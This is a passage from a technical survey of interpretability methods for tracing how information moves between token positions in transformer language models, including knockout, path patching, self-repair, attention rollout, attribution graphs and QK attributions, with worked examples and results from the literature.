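Knockout shows that a transfer matters, but not what information it carries. To find out, Geva and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to vectors from the middle of the network to score every word in the vocabulary. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the highest-scoring words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

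For each subject, they collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it and measured what share of the vector's top 50 words were among them. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the other positions they compared. In GPT-2, the best-scoring of the subject's token embeddings reached only 19.3% on average, so the model adds many of these associations as it processes the text. Setting the MLP outputs at that position to zero for ten early layers cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. Early MLPs therefore add most of these associations, a process the paper calls subject enrichment.

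Attention then seems to select one association from many. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention layer added to the last position a vector whose top word was the model's final answer. In the subject's own vector, that word ranked only about 1,000th on average. The share of prompts fell to 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the subject and to 31.5% when it could not attend to the other words, so the selection depends on both.

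These results complicate the claim by Meng and colleagues that middle-layer MLPs store facts, because early MLPs supply much of the information about the subject and some attention heads seem to store facts too. In 30.2% of the cases where attention produced the answer in GPT-2, a head's OV weights linked a subject token to that answer. The evidence is weaker for what the vectors contain than for when information moves, because the logit lens only approximates their content, especially in early layers.

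### Other languages and a different architecture

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, repeated the knockout experiment on Llama-3.2-3B with prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, using a window of six layers. They marked the relation words by hand, so in "The main religion practiced in United States is" they blocked "religion" and "practiced" rather than every word outside the subject. In all six languages, information from the relation and the subject reached the last position in layers 10 to 20.

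In the logit lens at layer 16, the relation was the top word at the last position in 43% of English prompts but only 33% of the others. The correct English answer appeared most often around layer 21, again after the relation.

The relation does not always arrive first, however. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) tested three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5, in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* In all three, the subject's information mattered most in later layers. The other words mattered most in early layers in XGLM but remained important to the end, while in EuroLLM and mT5 their importance peaked once early and once late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockout alone cannot determine the path of the relation. They also found that in most languages other than English, MLPs in XGLM and EuroLLM produced the answer at the last position without an attention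 layer producing it first.

The late transfer from the subject also occurs in Mamba, a family of language models that have no softmax attention and instead update a running state token by token. This calculation can be rewritten as a table of weights between pairs of positions. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) sets chosen entries of that table to zero in windows of nine layers. Because there is no softmax, the removed weight isn't redistributed to other positions. The experiments used 672 facts that all the models in the main comparison recalled correctly.

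In Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and GPT-2, blocking information flow from the subject to the last position consistently hurt performance when done in layers somewhat past the middle of the network. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Other results depended on the architecture. GPT-2 relied on the relation words in early layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later ones. Mamba also lacked the strong first-token effect, which fits the idea that the softmax causes this effect.

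When Endy and colleagues blocked the connection from the last position to itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They don't explain why. Blocking a connection evidently does more than remove the information it carries, so an isolated change in probability is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

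The number of layers blocked at once also matters in small models. A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the smallest Mamba-1's layers, and with that window its pattern looked different from those of the larger models. With smaller windows, its pattern was closer to theirs.

### Path patching

Knockout blocks every head in a layer, so it cannot show which head used a connection or which later component depended on the result. Path patching can show both because it changes only what one head sends to one chosen receiver.

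*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique to explain how GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) does the "John and Mary" task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

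1. Run the original sentence and save the output of every head.
2. Run a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer.
3. Choose a sending head and a receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final logits.
4. Run the original sentence again, but compute the receiver's input as if the sender had produced its output from the second version. All other heads between the two keep their original outputs.
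5. Let the layers after the receiver run normally, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Wang and colleagues began with the final logits as the receiver and worked backwards. Three heads in the late layers had a large positive effect on the answer. At the last position, these "name movers" give "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average and copy whichever name they attend to. Two other heads also attend to names but lower those names' logits.

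The next step was to ask what makes the name movers prefer "Mary". Path patching into their queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8, which Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads themselves attend mostly to the second "John", so the researchers traced what other heads had written there. The main connections are these:

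| Information moves from | To | Heads responsible | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "John" | "went" | Previous token heads | The fact that "John" came just before |
| "went" | Second "John" | Induction heads | Where the first "John" is, and that the name repeats |
| First "John" | Second "John" | Duplicate token heads | Where the first "John" is, and that the name repeats |
| Second "John" | Last position | S-inhibition heads | Which name, and above all which place, to avoid |
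| "Mary" | Last position | Name movers | The name "Mary" |

Much of the information moved here is a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. In separate tests, patching in a false position at the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8%. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which uses the same task, describes the main signal as an instruction not to attend to either the first or the second name in the opening clause, depending on the sentence.

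The full circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over three-name sentences, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. The explanation leaves out the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without the ones above the first layer.

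### Zeroing attention or replacing it

An informal 2023 project used this circuit to check two simpler methods. Two participants in a training course did the project in one week and say it lacks rigour, but the comparison is useful because the important connections were already known.

They first zeroed attention after the softmax for each pair of positions in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and ranked the pairs by the change in logit difference. The top ten included four of the five connections in the table above. Zeroing the fifth, from the first "John" to the second, changed the logit difference by only 0.1. The top ten also included connections with no obvious role in the task, such as those from "When" to "and" and from "and" to both occurrences of "John". They suspected that zeroing these connections damaged the model more generally. Because "and" is only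 the third word, it has few positions to attend to, and losing one may disrupt it badly.

The second method left attention switched on but replaced what the target read from the source with keys and values from a prompt with three different names. These odd connections then disappeared. The connection from "When" had to disappear, because the first word is the same in both prompts and replacing it changes nothing. Zeroing, by contrast, removes everything the target reads from the source, relevant or not. Like patching, the replacement method requires a suitable second prompt of the same length, which is hard to write for long texts.

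The two methods also disagreed about the word "gave". Zeroing showed an important connection out of it, while replacement showed one into it. The word may pick up information from the second "John" just before it and relay that information to the end, which would be a route that the published circuit lacks.

The project next tested Pythia-2.8B on a Python program of several hundred tokens. The program defines a class for points, three classes of shapes called A, B and C, and several functions, then creates one variable for each shape class. It ends with a call to `calculate_circumference`, and the model has to fill in the variable. The right answer is `bar`. To find it, the model has to combine two distant lines: the function's definition, which requires an object of class B, and the line that creates `bar` as one.

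Zeroing attention between each pair of tokens revealed clusters of connections around these two definitions. Most of the connections were weak, with effects just over 0.1, and only the variable's name had a strong connection to the end of the prompt. A list of the ten strongest connections would have missed most of both clusters. When the participants grouped the tokens by line, strong connections ran directly from the two definitions to the call. The participants suggest that information gathers near the end of each definition and moves from there to the end of the prompt. This is a hypothesis to test, because it comes from one prompt and one model, and the map also contained unexplained connections, including many from the first line break.

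### When other heads take over

Weak effects are hard to interpret because a model can compensate for what the experimenter removes, which researchers call self-repair. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, had taken over. Four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four had been doing something different.

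Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top word. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This is surprising because replacing a layer's output should also harm the later layers that depend on it, which would make the total effect at least as large.

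To find out why, they remeasured the direct effect of every later layer after the removal. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. Late MLPs, which normally push the top word's logit down, helped by pushing it down less.

Suppose one head adds 2.0 to the logit difference for "Thursday", a later head adds 0.3, and a late MLP subtracts 0.8. When an experimenter removes the first head, the later head adds 1.3 and the MLP subtracts only 0.3. These two changes restore 1.5 of the 2.0 lost, so the logit difference falls by only 0.5. An experimenter who looked only at this fall would underestimate the first head's normal contribution by a factor of four.

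*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. It divided the change in the logit by the head's direct effect, which gives −0.25 in the example. A value of −1 means no repair, and 0 means complete repair. Many heads in later layers had values between the two, so self-repair is common there but incomplete.

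Self-repair can hide a real connection between positions. Someone who disabled only the name movers would conclude that the last position hardly depends on attention to "Mary". Attention knockout is less prone to this error because it blocks all heads in a window of layers, including any backups there that read the same position. It does not prevent the error when a backup reads a second copy of the fact at another position, or when late MLPs compensate for the loss.

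Comparing direct and total effects shows whether repair has happened, and measuring the later components again shows which ones were responsible. The replacement outputs should come from many other prompts, because the effect can vary a lot between them, as McGrath and colleagues found when they used 15. Path patching straight to the logits holds later heads at their original outputs, so they can't compensate. That is why it identified the name movers even though the model could still do the task without them.

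Removing several components together also helps. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from their circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit were complete, the removal should affect both equally. It did when they chose heads at random or removed a whole class, such as all the name movers. But when they built sets one head at a time to make the circuit and model differ as much as possible, the two logit differences ended up as much as 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. So the model has routes for this task that the circuit doesn't include, even though the task has been closely studied.

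## Tracing routes by attribution and explaining where attention goes

Attribution methods work from a single ordinary run of the model, while patching and knockout need at least one extra run for every connection they test. Each vector in the residual stream is a sum, so attribution methods divide the credit for the sum among its parts, and repeat this layer by layer until the credit reaches the tokens of the prompt. This takes much less computation, but it only describes what the model added up in that run. Testing whether the answer would have changed without a given part still requires an intervention.

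### Attention rollout

Earlier layers mix information from other words into each position's vector, so attention to a position in a higher layer is not simply attention to the word there. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) corrects for this mixing with attention rollout, which multiplies together the attention weights of successive layers.

Write $P_\ell$ for the average attention weights of the heads in layer $\ell$, with one row for each reading position. A layer adds its attention output to the vector already at a position, so rollout gives half the credit to attention and half to that existing vector, which the identity matrix $I$ represents:

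$$A_\ell = 0.5\,P_\ell + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1.$$

Suppose a two-layer model reads "Maria said she". At "she", the weights on the three words are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 in layer 1, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in layer 2. With invented weights for "said" as well, the matrices are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.4&0.6&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0\\0.05&0.4&0.55\end{pmatrix}.$$

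The bottom row of $A_2A_1$ is (0.265, 0.405, 0.330), which gives the credit of each word for the final vector at "she". The share of "Maria" is a sum over three paths:

$$0.05 \times 1 \;+\; 0.4 \times 0.4 \;+\; 0.55 \times 0.1 \;=\; 0.265.$$

In the first path, "she" reads "Maria" directly in layer 2. In the second, "said" picks up information about Maria in layer 1 and "she" reads it from there. In the third, "she" reads "Maria" in layer 1 and keeps the result. The second path accounts for 60% of the credit, but someone who looked only at layer 2, where "Maria" receives a weight of 0.1, would miss it.

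Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the right class changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a sentiment task with a different model, they used input gradients for the comparison, and the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

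Rollout treats an attention weight as the share of information moved, which is often wrong. A head can give "said" a weight of 0.8 while its OV part maps the vector there to nearly zero, as happens with attention sinks. Two heads can also add opposite vectors that cancel. Rollout also assumes that attention and the existing vector contribute equally, and it ignores the MLPs.

Abnar and Zuidema point out that causal masking biases rollout towards early tokens, though their own model had no mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there. If every position in the three-word example spread its attention evenly over the words it could attend to, rollout through twelve layers would give "Maria" 94% of the credit at "she". Abnar and Zuidema advise normalising for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using rollout on models with a causal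 mask.

### Scoring what each head adds

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, score the vectors that heads add to the residual stream instead of the attention weights. If a vector $y$ is the sum of $z_1, \dots, z_m$, the importance of each part is its share of a quantity called proximity:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}.$$

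Here $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $y$. A part scores highly if subtracting it from $y$ leaves little behind. The measure comes from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022).

In this invented example, a single head writes to the position of "she", where the residual stream already holds (2, 1).

| Part of the sum | Attention weight | Vector before weighting | Vector added | Proximity | Importance |
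|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing vector at "she" | none | none | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.4 |
| From "Maria" | 0.3 | (10, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 |
| From "said" | 0.5 | (0, −1) | (0, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| From "she" | 0.2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The new vector is (5, 0.5). "Maria" contributes most of it, although "said" receives more attention.

To find a route, Ferrando and Voita work from the output downwards:

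1. Start with the vector at the last position after the final layer.
2. Compute the importance of everything that went into it: the MLP output, the existing vector, and what each head brought from each position.
3. Keep the parts whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03, and drop the rest.
4. Move to the vectors that the surviving parts came from, and repeat down to the embeddings.

Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on 50 examples of the "John and Mary" task. That is about 100 times faster than the 8 minutes on one GPU they cite for ACDC, an automated form of patching.

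In GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, but they also included several heads outside the published circuit that were active on almost every prompt. These heads were equally active on sentences with three different names, so they disappeared from the results when Ferrando and Voita compared the two kinds of sentence. Attribution finds everything that contributed to a prediction, including components that process English in general, which patching misses because it finds only what differs between two prompts.

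Patching results therefore depend on the second prompt. In another well-studied task, GPT-2 must continue sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. An earlier patching study used "01" as the first year in its comparison prompts. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads important for the original prompts were just as important for the "01" prompts, perhaps because the model still has to avoid "00". When they used "00" as the first year, the heads that compare numbers became less important. They take this as a sign that patching is fragile. It also shows that a quick check of the comparison prompt can be useful.

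The method was also fast enough to survey 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 (7 billion parameters). The most important heads included those that read the previous token and those that join the pieces of a split word. At the first full stop in a text, attention and MLP outputs contributed almost nothing in most layers, and the position acted as an attention sink for later tokens, as the special token that marks the beginning of a text usually does. This was true even of the full stop in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence. A full stop that receives a lot of attention therefore doesn't necessarily hold a summary of the text before it.

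### Strong paths and weak ones

Pruning can discard a route whose importance is spread over many weak connections. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, give an example from a model that reasons about images, where the decisive evidence was a patch showing an officer's cap. Attribution that counted only direct contributions to the answer ranked this patch 164th of 176. Following the strongest path through the model's written reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to 2nd.

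Yuan and colleagues also compared methods by deleting input tokens, starting with those each method ranked highest, and measuring how far the likelihood of the model's response fell. On one benchmark with images and text, the score, where lower is better, was 0.273 for rollout, 0.222 for Information Flow Routes and 0.180 for their own method. In the reverse test, which restores tokens in order of rank, rollout and Information Flow Routes scored practically the same, 0.501 and 0.507. These tests measure only how well a method ranks input tokens, so a method could score well and still be wrong about the heads and layers between the input and the response.

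### Adding signs and the query-key side

The scores in Information Flow Routes can't be negative, so they don't distinguish a head that lowers the right answer's logit from one that raises it. The method also treats attention weights as given, so it credits the head that copied "Mary" to the last position but not the heads that made it attend to "Mary".

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, add both. Their method, UNPACK, first measures how much each component's output raises or lowers the answer's logit. It then passes this signed credit back to whatever supplied the component's values, keys and queries. The credit for keys relies on a simple property of attention scores. If $x_j^{(c)}$ is what component $c$ wrote at position $j$, then for a fixed query

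$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_c q_i \cdot W_K x_j^{(c)}.$$

So each earlier component has its own share of the score. Adding the same amount to every position's score doesn't change the softmax, so UNPACK measures how much a component's share varies between positions.

On 100 "John and Mary" prompts in GPT-2 small, one version of UNPACK ranked "Mary" as the most important token 97% of the time when it sent credit through queries, keys and values, but only 21% of the time when it left out queries and values. A high rank for "Mary" is weak evidence by itself, because any method that detects copying would give the copied name a lot of credit. Chen and colleagues therefore traced the model's preference for "John", which appears twice, as well. The first "John" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%, whereas a name that appeared once received 23.9% in that second position. This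 fits the published circuit, in which the second "John" triggers the suppression of the name.

UNPACK also recovered the circuit's main connections along the right paths. For instance, the S-inhibition heads were typically the strongest influence on the name movers' queries. Chen and colleagues had to look at the query path specifically to see this, because MLPs and early heads accumulate large scores over many layers just by lying on many paths. They tested the method only on this task, in GPT-2 small and five Pythia models.

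### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

A single head or MLP can write many kinds of information, so researchers try to split vectors into features, which are learned directions that ideally each represent one thing, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few features from a very large set. A transcoder does something similar for the computation inside an MLP.

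An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt influence each other. Each node is a feature at some position and layer, and each edge measures how much one feature contributes to another. Researchers freeze the attention weights at their values on that prompt to keep these contributions additive, so the graph can show what information a head copied, but not why the head attended where it did.

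For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" to the output "Sally", meaning that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why it selected that token over the others. Similarly, the graph for the multiple-choice question connected the letter B to the answer B without showing why the model selected B over A or C.

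In *Progress on Attention*, an informal account of unfinished work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tried adding features of the attention layers' outputs to these graphs. The new features helped show in which layer information moved, but they were often easy to guess from the old graph and did not explain the attention weights. Jermyn and colleagues came to see explaining those weights as the main unsolved problem.

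### QK attributions

Kamath and colleagues address the problem by splitting the attention score itself into features. Write the residual stream at the reading position as features $f_m$ with strengths $u_m$, and at the source position as features $g_n$ with strengths $w_n$. Leaving aside the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K x_j = \sum_m \sum_n u_m w_n \, \big(f_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K g_n\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

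The error terms cover whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Each remaining term pairs one feature at the reading position with one at the source, and sorting these terms by size shows which pairs raised or lowered the score most.

The following invented terms explain a head's score for "Sally" when it reads from the second "Aunt":

| At the second "Aunt" | "Any name" at "Sally" | "Name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally" |
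|---|---|---|
| "The current word is Aunt" | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Bias | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The error terms add another 0.4, bringing the score to 5.2. If the text also mentions a Peter who isn't anyone's uncle, his name lacks the second feature and scores 1.9. The softmax turns differences in score into ratios of attention, so "Sally" receives $e^{3.3}$, or about 27 times, as much attention as "Peter". Without the second feature, the two names would receive equal attention.

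To find out which heads are worth explaining, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's contribution to an edge of the graph, its head loading. For a source feature with direction $f_s$ and strength $u_s$, and a target feature with direction $f_t$ and strength $u_t$, the loading of head $h$ is

$$u_s\, u_t \,\big(f_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h f_s\big)\, a^h_{ts},$$

where $a^h_{ts}$ is the head's attention weight from the target position to the source position. The term in brackets measures how well the head's OV part converts the source feature into the target feature. If the strengths are 2 and 3, a head with a conversion of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8 has a loading of 2.4. Another head with a weight of 0.9 but a conversion of only 0.05 has a loading of 0.27.

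The formula works only for edges between neighbouring layers. If two features are many layers apart, information can pass through a different chain of heads for each combination of layers and positions, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore place SAE features at every layer, so that no edge passes through heads in more than one layer, although several heads in the same layer can still share an edge. This makes the treatment of MLPs less reliable, because their influence on these features is no longer linear and may differ on another prompt.

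### Testing the explanations

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt, and later heads used that mark to find "Sally". The QK attributions show that the first group attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because a feature for first names at "Sally" matched a feature for titles at "Aunt". The later heads responded to names in general as well as to the mark.

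To stop the model from repeating "Sally", the researchers had to suppress the mark in roughly the 3% to 10% of all heads with the highest loadings. When they also froze the attention of the remaining heads, they got the same effect by suppressing the mark in fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that self-repair otherwise compensates for the suppression.

Several matches can contribute independently to one attention score. In one example, the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue", and the model predicted "Sue" after a later "Aunt Mary". One pair of features matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and another matched the two mentions of an aunt. A label such as "induction head" would describe only the first match.

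For the multiple-choice question, much of the heads' attention to the "correct answer" feature at option B came from the query bias, so they tended to attend to correct answers in any context. Features signalling that a multiple-choice answer was due strengthened this attention. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B, and in further runs also added it to option A or C. These interventions changed the model's answer, which they take as confirmation of this explanation. How the model identified 1945 as correct remains partly unknown, because error terms obscured the information arriving from the question.

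An example about bananas shows why the query-key side can matter more than the copied content. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, much of the information behind the answer came from fairly general features at "banana", which didn't explain why the answers differed. But different heads carried that information. One group attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another did so when they clashed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". There was no clear sign that the model first recalled the colour of bananas and then compared it with the colour in the question.

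These interventions make QK attributions more convincing than plausible feature names alone would, but each case is a single prompt the researchers chose. The method also explains a single position's score, while attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative terms, but someone still has to search them for the important competing positions. The terms also omit the positional information from rotary encoding, so they can't explain, for example, how a head picks the most recent of several titled names.

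### Two approaches without SAEs

Training SAEs for every layer takes a lot of compute, and their errors can hide part of the explanation. Two methods from 2026 work directly with the model's queries, keys and weights.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start with a feature they want to find, such as the category of a word. They collect many pairs of queries and keys in which the category matches, and many in which it doesn't, while keeping other properties as equal as possible. They then subtract one average from the other:

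$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

Suppose the first coordinate of both vectors is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second holds something unrelated to category. The unrelated part contributes equally to both averages, here 0.5, and cancels:

$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

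Only the first coordinate remains. In a real head, a singular value decomposition (SVD) of $\Delta C$ finds the corresponding directions for queries and keys. The number of large singular values shows how many dimensions the feature takes up.

Lee and colleagues applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct that, given a list and a category, attend to the items in that category. Each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, took up one dimension. Swapping these components between the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal, moved much of the attention from one to the other, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed where it was, so the heads also used features that the method had not found. In heads that look up which box holds an object, the signal for the object's place in the list took up two or three dimensions, and the signal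 for its identity took up nine or ten.

Because the score is linear in the query, researchers can also divide it into a part for each known feature and a remainder. The remainder shows how much of the score is still unexplained, and the parts can reveal a wrong option that scored well on one feature but lost overall. The main drawback is that researchers must know which feature to look for. The method can also fail to separate two features if the head has compressed them into too few dimensions, as happened in small models that Lee and colleagues trained for the purpose.

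Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, require neither a named feature nor a set of matched prompts. Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attended from one token to another on a single prompt:

1. Apply an SVD to the head's QK matrix. This yields pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, whose contributions add up to the score.
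2. Split the residual stream into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs and the token embedding. One component's output along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax.
4. Remove the signals in order, largest first, until the weight falls below a chosen threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

Step 3 accounts for competition between positions, which QK attributions don't. A signal that adds 2 to every position's score has no effect on attention, so it gets no credit. An earlier version of the method used scores before the softmax and produced much larger circuits. For the "John and Mary" task in Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit shrank from 688 components to 87, and from 7,086 connections to 215.

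Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from examples, then tested whether the description distinguished strong examples from random ones. By this standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The descriptions are suggestive at best, since another language model judged them. The threshold for calling a signal interpretable is a rule of thumb, and the method does not trace why an MLP produced a signal.

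Analysing prompts one at a time showed that GPT-2 small used different signals depending on the order of the names, which averaging over prompts would hide. When the right name came second in the opening clause, an important name mover head received a signal that Franco and colleagues' pipeline labelled "second item in a parallel pair". When it came first, the same head relied on more general signals about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording than with the order of the names.

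Contrastive covariance gives a clearer result than ACC++ for a known feature in a model of moderate size, because it measures what is left unexplained and tests the directions it finds on new prompts. ACC++ is better suited to exploring an unfamiliar prompt. However, more than two thirds of the signals in Gemma-2 2B are still unlabelled, so ACC++ circuits show where the signals came from more reliably than what they mean.

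### How the same heads behave on other text

An explanation based on one prompt can make a head's role seem narrower than it is. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, introduce a tool that shows what a head does across a large collection of text, together with its QK attributions. They used it to re-examine the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that had selected answers to multiple-choice questions. None of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head also helped the model choose a sentiment label and continue a dialogue between two speakers. It seemed to attend to content that the model had marked as relevant to what would come next in its output, although Luger and colleagues aren't sure that this covers everything the head does.

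Another head was known for measuring line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also connected the pieces of long words and of years, such as the tokens "1" and "776" in 1776. QK attributions for individual years suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. But when Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. Correctly explaining several examples may therefore not reveal the rule the head follows.

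A third head, which had appeared to connect places in no clear pattern, attends less to items that belong together. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of them was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. The vectors of a country and its own cities start out somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the similarity falls to −0.47, which reduces the attention between them.

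The same head also attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied a feature for Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. This connection would have looked like noise on a map of attention between words, because the relevant information was in the vector at "a" and was unrelated to the word itself.

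Luger and colleagues still examine one pair of positions at a time, so they can't detect rules that depend on competition between positions, such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". They also note that there is less research on heads that often attend over long distances than on other heads.

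## Tracing prompts of thousands of tokens

Patching and knockout become very slow on long prompts, because a longer prompt needs more runs and each run takes longer. For a 10,000-token prompt and a 32-layer model, patching each residual stream vector separately takes 320,000 runs. Blocking attention between each pair of positions separately takes about 50 million, even for a single window of layers. Grouping the tokens into 100 chunks reduces the number of pairs to 4,950. The times in the table assume one second per run.

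| Test | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patch every position at every layer | 320,000 | 3.7 days |
| Block every pair of positions | about 50 million | 19 months |
| Block every pair of chunks | 4,950 | 83 minutes |

The numbers are even higher for smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

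Memory is the other limit. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, calculate that one head's attention pattern over 100,000 tokens takes up 20 gigabytes. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 8 heads each, so storing all its patterns would take 5.4 terabytes. (The paper gives 3.84, which doesn't fit its own figure for one pattern.)

A test that blocks only attention from the last position can save computation without losing accuracy. The causal mask guarantees that no earlier vector changes, so the software can reuse the key-value cache and recompute only the last position. Testing each of 10,000 source positions this way means processing 10,000 token vectors, as many as in one ordinary run over the prompt. But this finds only information that the last position gets directly from the source. Looking for information relayed through other positions still requires blocking attention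 between earlier positions.

### Testing chunks first

A researcher can start with large chunks and split only the ones that matter:

1. Divide the prompt at natural boundaries, such as sentences, lines of code or turns of a conversation. Keep the first token separate, because it is often an attention sink.
2. Patch or block all the tokens of a chunk together and measure the effect.
3. Split the chunks with large effects into smaller chunks or single tokens, and repeat.

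Suppose the last position reads from four chunks of $b$ tokens each. Testing every chunk, and then every token in those four, takes

$$\frac{10{,}000}{b} + 4b$$

runs. Chunks of 50 tokens need 400 runs, chunks of 10 need 1,040, and chunks of 500 need 2,020. Kramár and colleagues describe the same trade-off, and also a version with several levels of chunks.

Grouping tokens can reveal connections that are weak between individual tokens, as grouping by line did for the Python program described earlier. It can also hide strong connections when their effects cancel. If one token in a chunk raises the logit difference by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5, the chunk as a whole has no effect, so the researcher never splits it to find those tokens.

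In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured this problem in its most extreme form, where a method adds up a connection's scores over all positions. They ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task twice, once letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and once using absolute values. The two lists of the top 1% differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with only 3.9% when they used a single ranking method on different sets of prompts.

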